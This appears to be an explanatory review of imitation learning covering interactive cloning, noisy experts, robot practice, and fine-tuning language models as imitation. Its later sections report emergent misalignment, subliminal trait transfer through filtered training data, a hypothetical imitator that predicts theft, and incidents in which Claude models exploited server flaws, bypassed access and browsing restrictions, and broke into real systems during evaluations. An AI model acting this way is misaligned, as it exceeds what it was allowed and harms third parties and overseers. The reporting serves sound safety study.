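The number of questions grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate value functions, however complicated the expert's policy is. But it also grows as $H^5/\varepsilon^4$ if an attempt can earn at most one point and the learner may lose $\varepsilon$ of it. With $H = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is $10^{14}$ before logarithmic factors. A refined version needs on the order of $10^8$ questions but still around $10^{14}$ practice runs. Like the guarantee for E3, this shows that the task is possible in principle, but the bound is too large to help plan how many questions or practice runs to use.

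Viano and colleagues also prove that no offline method can do the same. A small example shows why. At the first step, the learner starts in one of many places and presses one of two buttons, which take it to room A or room B. Which button leads where depends on the starting place. Each room contains a lever that earns the point if the learner pushes it the right way. The expert knows both levers but always goes to room A, so no recording shows room B. From an unfamiliar starting place, an offline learner will end up in room B half the time, without knowing which way to push. Only two value functions are possible, one for each direction, and asking the expert once in room B would reveal which is correct. A learner that can't ask has to memorize the right button for every starting place. By their theorem, an offline learner needs at least on the order of $N/\varepsilon$ demonstrations for $N$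 states, even though the task has two steps and the class contains two value functions.

In the experiments, the expert was a network with two layers of 64 units, and the learners' networks had between 2 and 64 units per layer. The offline methods had ten demonstrations, and the interactive methods had ten rounds of questions. Across four simple simulated control tasks, cloning and DAgger both did well at the full width but got worse as the learner's network shrank. A simplified version of OVI, which uses one policy for all steps, had the highest returns across the range and still did well with two units per layer. An offline method based on value functions generally deteriorated faster. Neither asking the expert, as DAgger also does, nor using value functions was therefore enough by itself to maintain performance with small networks.

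In another test, OVI's return approached the expert's while its trajectories stayed as different from the expert's as they had been at the start. OVI therefore loses a safety benefit of cloning, since a clone that matches the expert's actions takes the same precautions against hazards that nobody has written down. OVI's guarantee covers only rewards for which its class of value functions includes the expert's, so it gives no protection against a hazard that the class leaves out.

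### Experts who slip

Interaction also helps when the expert makes random errors. In Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, the learner can observe only a noisy expert,

$$\pi_\eta = (1-\eta)\,\pi_E + \eta\,\nu.$$

At each step, the expert takes the intended action with probability $1-\eta$ and otherwise takes an action drawn from a noise distribution $\nu$. The learner has to match the expert's noise-free policy, $\pi_E$, which it never observes.

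To find out what the clean expert does at step 100 of a clean attempt, an offline learner may need a recording that reaches that step without a slip. The probability that a recording does so is about $(1-\eta)^H$. With 100 steps, this is 37% if $\eta$ is 1%, 0.6% if $\eta$ is 5%, and about one in five billion if $\eta$ is 20%. Sriraman and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any offline method needs a number of demonstrations that grows exponentially with the horizon, even if the clean expert never randomizes and the learner knows exactly what the noise is like.

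An interactive learner gets around this because it does the acting. The expert's slips then spoil some of the answers but do not change where the attempt goes next. The learner can reach step 100 by its own clean actions, ask there, and let repeated answers outvote the noise. Sriraman and colleagues' algorithm, NAIL, needs a number of rounds of the order of

$$\frac{H^2 \log M}{\varepsilon^2 (1-\eta)^2}$$

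for a class of $M$ policies. For a deterministic expert, a variant needs no knowledge of the noise and has no dependence on $H$ at all. It does require the right answer to stand out. If the noise always falls on the same wrong action, it must affect fewer than half of the answers. If it spreads evenly over ten actions, it can affect up to about 90%. A pilot's bad habit is not noise of this kind, because asking again produces the same wrong answer.

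NAIL resembles *on-policy distillation*, in which a student language model learns to imitate a teacher model by writing its own answer and receiving the teacher's probabilities for each next word. Sriraman and colleagues compared the methods on a task of adding 31 numbers and finding the remainder after division by 7, with the working written out. Cloning learned fastest when the teacher had no added errors. They then gave the teacher a 20% chance of a first error at each step and made everything after that error random. Cloning and ordinary on-policy distillation learned nothing from more than a million interactions, while a practical version of NAIL reached perfect accuracy.

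The main difference is that NAIL's student always writes its most probable next word, whereas the ordinary method samples at random and so adds errors of its own. On school mathematics problems, one of the two versions of NAIL learned something from a teacher so noisy that it got every problem wrong, while every other method scored zero. So letting the student act is not enough in practice if its actions are noisy.

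### Cloning first, then practice

An expert's answers teach the learner to do what the expert would do, but to do better, the learner needs some measure of success. Waymo's *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) combined imitation with reinforcement learning on simple rewards to train a policy on more than 100,000 miles of city driving. It was the first large use of this combination in driving. Imitation alone was good enough in easy situations that the recordings covered well, but in the most dangerous test scenarios, the combination had over 38% fewer failures than imitation alone. Practice in a simulator puts nobody at risk, but the policy learns only about dangers that the simulator reproduces.

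Recent work has applied the practice to real robots. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a vision-language-action model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence and a training method called RECAP. The robot attempts a task, people mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and an operator sometimes steps in to correct it. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success. Suppose it predicts 100 more steps at one point in folding a shirt and, 50 steps later, predicts 30 more. The robot is now on course to take 80 steps from that first point instead of 100, so the actions in between count as better than expected. The policy trains on all the data, with each action labeled good or bad, and at run time its instructions always include the "good" label.

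On the hardest tasks, espresso making and varied laundry, one or more rounds of this more than doubled the number completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping. Amin and colleagues doubt that corrections alone would be enough, because taking over disrupts the task, operators vary in quality, and a correction can prevent a large mistake but will not make the robot faster.

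*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) tested two-armed robots on five tasks, starting from cloned policies that succeeded in 36.3% of attempts on average. It measured two later stages separately, first human-gated corrections and then practice without corrections, in which people only marked the outcomes, reset the scene and watched for danger.

| Success rate | Average of five tasks | Charging a phone | Packing a phone box |
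|---|---|---|---|
| After human corrections | 81.0% | 60.0% | 79.2% |
| After the robots' own practice | 97.3% | 97.5% | 98.3% |
| People operating the robots remotely | 80.6% | 71.7% | 75.0% |

On average, the policies performed about as well as human operators after corrections, and much better than them after practice. In the practice stage, the policy copied only actions from successful attempts. After each failure, the software searched successful attempts for moments similar to the about three seconds just before the end of the failed one, and trained the policy on those moments more often.

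### What the practice costs

Packing the phone box took 96 robots one working day, about 660 robot-hours and 9,834 attempts. If the failure rate fell from 20.8% to 1.7% during that day, between 160 and 2,000 attempts failed. The improved policy avoids about 19 failures in every 100 attempts, so even 2,000 failures would be offset after about 10,500 further attempts. That is a good trade-off when a failure means a misplaced charger, but it would be a terrible one if a failure meant a crashed helicopter. The 1.7% figure is also uncertain, since two failures in 120 tests are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.5% to 5.9%.

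A small amount of practice can make a policy worse. With only eight robots, the practice stage lowered success on phone packing and on assembling a stool. With 16 robots, copying successful attempts at random, without searching for moments that resemble failures, lowered success on phone packing to 64.2%, well below its starting point. Corrections collected on a single robot could also make the policy worse than the original clone on the three harder tasks, perhaps because the policy adapted to one robot and one operator.

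Engineers can at least check each new version of the policy before relying on it. *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (2026) describes a cycle of collecting a batch of attempts, updating the policy offline and testing it on the robot, which allows an independent check between updates. The Stanford group's loop of flying and refitting had the same structure. The review also recommends reporting human interventions and safety incidents alongside success rates. The number of interventions matters because a high success rate may depend on an operator who keeps stepping in.

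García and Fernández measured how taking more risk affected performance. Their learner first cloned the existing helicopter controller, then practiced by adding small random changes to its own actions in known states, while the controller took over in unknown ones. The clone's average score was about −85,000 per flight. With moderate changes, the average over 5,000 practice flights was about −36,000, with no crashes. Changes ten times as large raised the average to about −15,000 but led to some crashes. In a simulated parking task, the learner got its best total score while colliding an average of 79 times in 500 attempts, and still larger changes caused more collisions and lowered the score.

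Much of the gain in hovering was therefore possible without a crash, but this was in a simulator, with a reliable controller ready to take over. García and Fernández also tripled the random error in the steering and ran the parking policy without exploration. The cloned policy had parked without a collision before, but now it hit the walls repeatedly.

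## Demonstrations in language models, and imitation as a safety proposal

A language model can practice writing without the risk of hitting a wall, as a robot might, because it produces only text, which can be deleted. Language models also learn largely by imitation. Developers first train a network to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of human writing. In *supervised fine-tuning*, they then train it on example questions paired with good answers. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) classify both stages as imitation learning in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

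Fine-tuning a language model on example answers is behavior cloning. The state is the question and the answer so far, the action is the next token, and training minimizes the same log loss used to clone a helicopter policy. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, point out that the dynamics are deterministic, because each new state is the old text plus one token. The learner therefore doesn't have to estimate them. The reward usually comes only at the end, such as one point for a correct answer.

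The dynamics are no longer known when the model works as an *agent*, meaning that software uses its output to run commands, open web pages or fill in forms. The next state then includes whatever a website or server sends back. Submitting a form also has effects that deleting the text won't undo.

### Many correct answers

A math problem can have millions of correct solutions that differ in approach, wording and punctuation. Cloning tries to learn how often the expert would write each one, although any of them would be acceptable. Suppose there are 100 questions with ten correct answers each. Only one reward function marks exactly those answers as correct. But an expert might use any nonempty subset of the ten answers to each question. Even if the expert always chooses evenly within the subset, there are $1{,}023^{100}$ possible policies, or about $10^{301}$.

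Joshi and colleagues therefore assume that the reward function, rather than the expert's policy, belongs to a small class. They prove that maximizing likelihood, as fine-tuning does, can fail under this assumption. Their own method resembles Syed and Schapire's game between a learner and an opponent. If the demonstrated answers are always correct, the number of demonstrations it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of candidate reward functions. However, the method treats a whole answer as a single action, and Viano and colleagues object that searching over complete answers is computationally intractable. Their interactive algorithm, OVI, avoids this search by choosing one token at a time, but it must be able to query the expert.

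Others have applied inverse reinforcement learning to text. Wulfmeier and colleagues add a term to the usual likelihood objective so that training accounts for whole sequences. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) infers an explicit reward from eight features of an answer, including its length, its topics, and helpfulness and harmlessness scores from another language model. The model then trains by adversarial imitation, with a classifier that classifies answers using only these features. This training requires fresh samples, but they are only text.

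Despite the paper's title, the demonstrator was GPT-5.1, another language model. The table shows how often an AI judge preferred the trained model's answers to those of the original three-billion-parameter model, excluding ties.

| Training | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| Inferred reward | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| Cloning, then inferred reward | 85.8% | 65.5% |
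| Cloning, then maximizing the helpfulness and harmlessness scores | 73.8% | — |

Maximizing the two scores made the cloned model worse, while matching the demonstrations on those scores improved it. The reward for matching did not come from the demonstrations alone, because a separately trained model produced the scores.

### Imitating people for safety

Some researchers have proposed that advanced AI should imitate people instead of optimizing an outcome, because a good imitator does only what its demonstrator might have done. An optimizer searches for the plan that scores highest, which may be one that no person would consider.

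In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, on Arbital, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano compares his version of this proposal with Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm. In his version, a classifier learns to tell the AI's behavior from a person's, and the AI learns to fool the classifier. In Abbeel and Ng's loop, the inferred weights serve as the classifier, and the planner tries to fool it. Christiano calls the correspondence "essentially perfect". He prefers "classifier" to "reward function" because the inferred reward need not be the true one.

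Christiano is especially interested in AIs that can't do everything the person does. Suppose a person playing a video game sometimes collects a star, and the AI can't learn to do this. The classifier may then learn that anyone who collects a star is human. An AI that spends its training chasing stars may end up with very few points, even if it could have matched the person's score in other ways. He suggests that the person inspect the classifier, stop collecting stars, and keep playing for a high score in ways the AI can copy. The dataset is then no longer fixed, because the person has to demonstrate again. He expects a sufficiently capable learner to need few such rounds.

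### An imitator that asks when its hypotheses disagree

Most theory about imitation assumes that the environment resets after each attempt. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, instead study an imitator in an environment that never resets. The imitator can hand any decision to the demonstrator.

The imitator starts with a list of hypotheses about the demonstrator's policy and a prior probability for each. Whenever the demonstrator acts, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. A hypothesis counts as *leading* if its probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and all the likelier ones. The imitator then takes each action $a$ with probability

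$$\min_{\pi' \in \text{leading}} \pi'(a \mid \text{history}),$$

and uses the leftover probability, $\theta$, to let the demonstrator choose.

Suppose the imitator has two leading hypotheses about what a driver will do at a yellow light. One gives a 90% chance of braking and a 10% chance of driving on, and the other gives 60% and 40%. The imitator brakes with probability 60%, drives on with probability 10%, and asks the driver with probability 30%. If the hypotheses agreed completely, it would never ask.

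Unlikely events stay unlikely as long as the demonstrator's true policy is among the leading hypotheses. In that case, the imitator takes any given action by itself with at most the demonstrator's probability. It may also ask the demonstrator, with probability $\theta$, and the demonstrator may choose that action. The action's total probability is therefore at most $1+\theta$ times what it would be if the demonstrator were always in control. If $\theta$ is 1% at each of 100 steps, no sequence of events becomes more than about 2.7 times as likely. An action the demonstrator would never take keeps a probability of zero.

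The weak point is how often the imitator asks. Cohen and colleagues prove that the sum of $\theta^3$ over the imitator's whole life has an expected value of at most

$$S = A\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right),$$

where $A$ is the number of actions and $w$ the prior probability of the true policy. Asking must become rarer, but it may do so slowly. For an event that has a very small probability $p$ under the demonstrator during the first $t$ steps, their bound on its probability under the imitator is roughly

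$$\frac{t^2 S}{(\log 1/p)^3}.$$

This bound goes to zero as $p$ does, but extremely slowly. With two actions, 1,000 steps, a generous prior of $w = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, it falls below 100% only if $p$ is below about $10^{-34{,}500}$. It therefore gives no useful limit for a crash that the demonstrator would cause once in a million attempts. The bound also covers only the cases where the true policy remains among the leading hypotheses throughout. The chance that it ever drops out is at most $\alpha/w$, or 10% here. A smaller $\alpha$ lowers that chance but raises $S$ steeply.

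The imitator did far better than this in a small simulation, where a travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, who leave if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. The simulation used about half a million hypotheses and ran for 32,768 time steps, and clients wanted a recommendation at about 12,300 of those steps. On average over 20 runs, the imitator asked the agent about 487 times, or for about 4% of the recommendations, and no client ever left.

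The theorem also assumes that the true policy is on the list of hypotheses. Cohen and colleagues concede that this is often unrealistic and that they can't offer general guidance on estimating $w$, which the designer needs to set $\alpha$. The demonstrator must also be ready to act at any moment. As with a learner that stops when its policies disagree, this requirement is easier to meet at a travel agency than in a helicopter in the middle of a flip.

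### Objections to imitation

Christiano agrees that Abbeel and Ng's method will never outperform the expert it imitates, which is true of a policy that matches the expert's averages exactly. But he points out that demonstrators can use AI systems themselves. A person with an AI assistant could demonstrate work that no person could do alone, and another AI could then learn to imitate the pair. Christiano calls it an open question how far this can go. AI assistance also weakens the case that imitation is safe, because the demonstrator's behavior then depends partly on an AI that may have faults of its own. He thinks the main problem with imitation is that copying a person is often harder than reaching the same goal by other means. The $10^{301}$ policies in the example above illustrate this.

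An accurate imitator also copies human faults. Christiano acknowledges that the 2004 method would reproduce every quirk of the expert that its features can measure. Sriraman and colleagues note that even typos and small inconsistencies in human text are known to harm language models. Cohen and colleagues partly defend imitation on the grounds that people keep the probability of most devastating events below 1%. Preserving those odds would be valuable, but 1% is far too high for a system that faces the same danger thousands of times.

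The hardest case is a predictor that fits all the demonstrations but pursues a different goal. For example, one hypothesis might describe the demonstrator correctly, while another makes the same predictions until the AI gains access to a bank account, then predicts a theft. If no demonstration involves a bank account, both hypotheses have the same error on every demonstration, and more demonstrations of the same kind will not show which is correct.

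Cohen and colleagues' imitator addresses this problem. Both hypotheses fit the data equally well, so the ratio between their probabilities never changes. If both are among the leading hypotheses when the AI reaches the bank account, the imitator uses the lower of the two probabilities they assign to theft, which is zero, and asks the demonstrator. Ordinary fine-tuning provides no such protection, because it produces one network rather than a set of competing hypotheses. A designer could train several networks and compare them, but they might all share the same fault, as the models of the pushed block did when the floor became slippery.

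### Narrow demonstrations with broad effects

Fine-tuning a language model on demonstrations can change behavior that the demonstrations do not cover. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a safety-trained model on example answers that contained insecure code. The model then gave misaligned answers to unrelated prompts such as "I am bored". Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) distinguishes it from an ordinary jailbreak, because the model can still refuse direct requests for harmful help. Later work produced the effect by fine-tuning Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports.

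The guarantees for behavior cloning apply only to questions from the same source as the training examples. A model can therefore imitate insecure code almost perfectly, as the theory predicts, and still behave worse on other questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment usually increased as the error on the narrow training data fell. They tried several learning-rate schedules to find a model that fit the data equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found only small differences.

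They also tested demonstrations written by people, using the most upvoted answers to chemistry questions on a question-and-answer site as one dataset and the most downvoted as another. Both datasets caused some misalignment, but the downvoted answers caused more. The upvoted answers may have caused misalignment because any further training can overwrite earlier safety training, so bad content in the demonstrations may not explain the whole effect.

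The damage varies by question, with harmlessness scores that can range from 73 to 99 (higher is better). The network's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning predicted only 20% to 50% of the variation in these scores afterwards, but that might still help developers decide which questions to test.

### Traits hidden in numbers

Removing bad content from demonstrations may not be enough either. Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered what they call *subliminal learning*, which Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, reproduced as follows:

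1. A written instruction tells a teacher model that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues random sequences of three-digit numbers.
3. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. A student model trains on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats.
5. The researchers ask the student about its favorite animal.

The student sometimes names cats far more often than it did before. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and for four animals in a small Qwen model. The instruction slightly changes the probabilities the teacher assigns to digits, and the log loss trains the student to match those probabilities. The student can do so by acquiring the teacher's bias.

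Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends heavily on the training method. *LoRA*, a form of fine-tuning that uses relatively few computing resources, leaves the original network unchanged and trains a small addition to it. The size of the addition depends on a number called the rank. The table shows how often a Qwen student's answers mentioned wolves after it was trained on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. Before training, 8.9% of the student's answers mentioned them.

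| Rank of the addition | 2 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that mention wolves | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 10.3% |

When the researchers trained the whole network instead, the effect disappeared. The effect also depended on the *system prompt*, a standing instruction at the start of each conversation. The student that mentioned wolves 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in training did so only 12.9% of the time without one.

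Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of LoRA, not a dependable way to transmit traits. The evidence is strong for the open models they tested, but they could not check the GPT models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. They also warn that someone could deliberately use the effect to hide a signal in training data. This matters because many demonstrations now come from other models. Wiliński and colleagues, for example, used demonstrations from GPT-5.1.

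### Live access to real systems

Developers of leading systems no longer rely on imitation alone. Wiliński and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which demonstrations guide fine-tuning while human preferences and automatic checks supply rewards for reinforcement learning. Developers also use on-policy distillation. A safety guarantee relative to a human demonstrator does not apply to a system trained this way, because later training rewards it for departing from the demonstrations.

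Such systems can do harm when they have live internet access. On October 9, 2026, the AI company Anthropic described unintended actions by its Claude models in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. It had also used link-shortening services to get around its browsing tool's limits. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

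All of this happened during evaluations and internal use, not during training, so it illustrates the risk of running a trained policy on real systems rather than the risk of a learner causing harm by exploring. A policy trained entirely offline would also pose that risk. These events don't show whether imitation or reinforcement learning caused the behavior.

More serious incidents occurred in evaluations. The UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise on a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In four other cases, Claude models broke into real systems after a configuration error connected a supposedly isolated test to the internet.

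Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning environments, for similar incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is some evidence that training had not caused comparable break-ins. However, Claude itself reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by the first stage of the search, and an earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four incidents.
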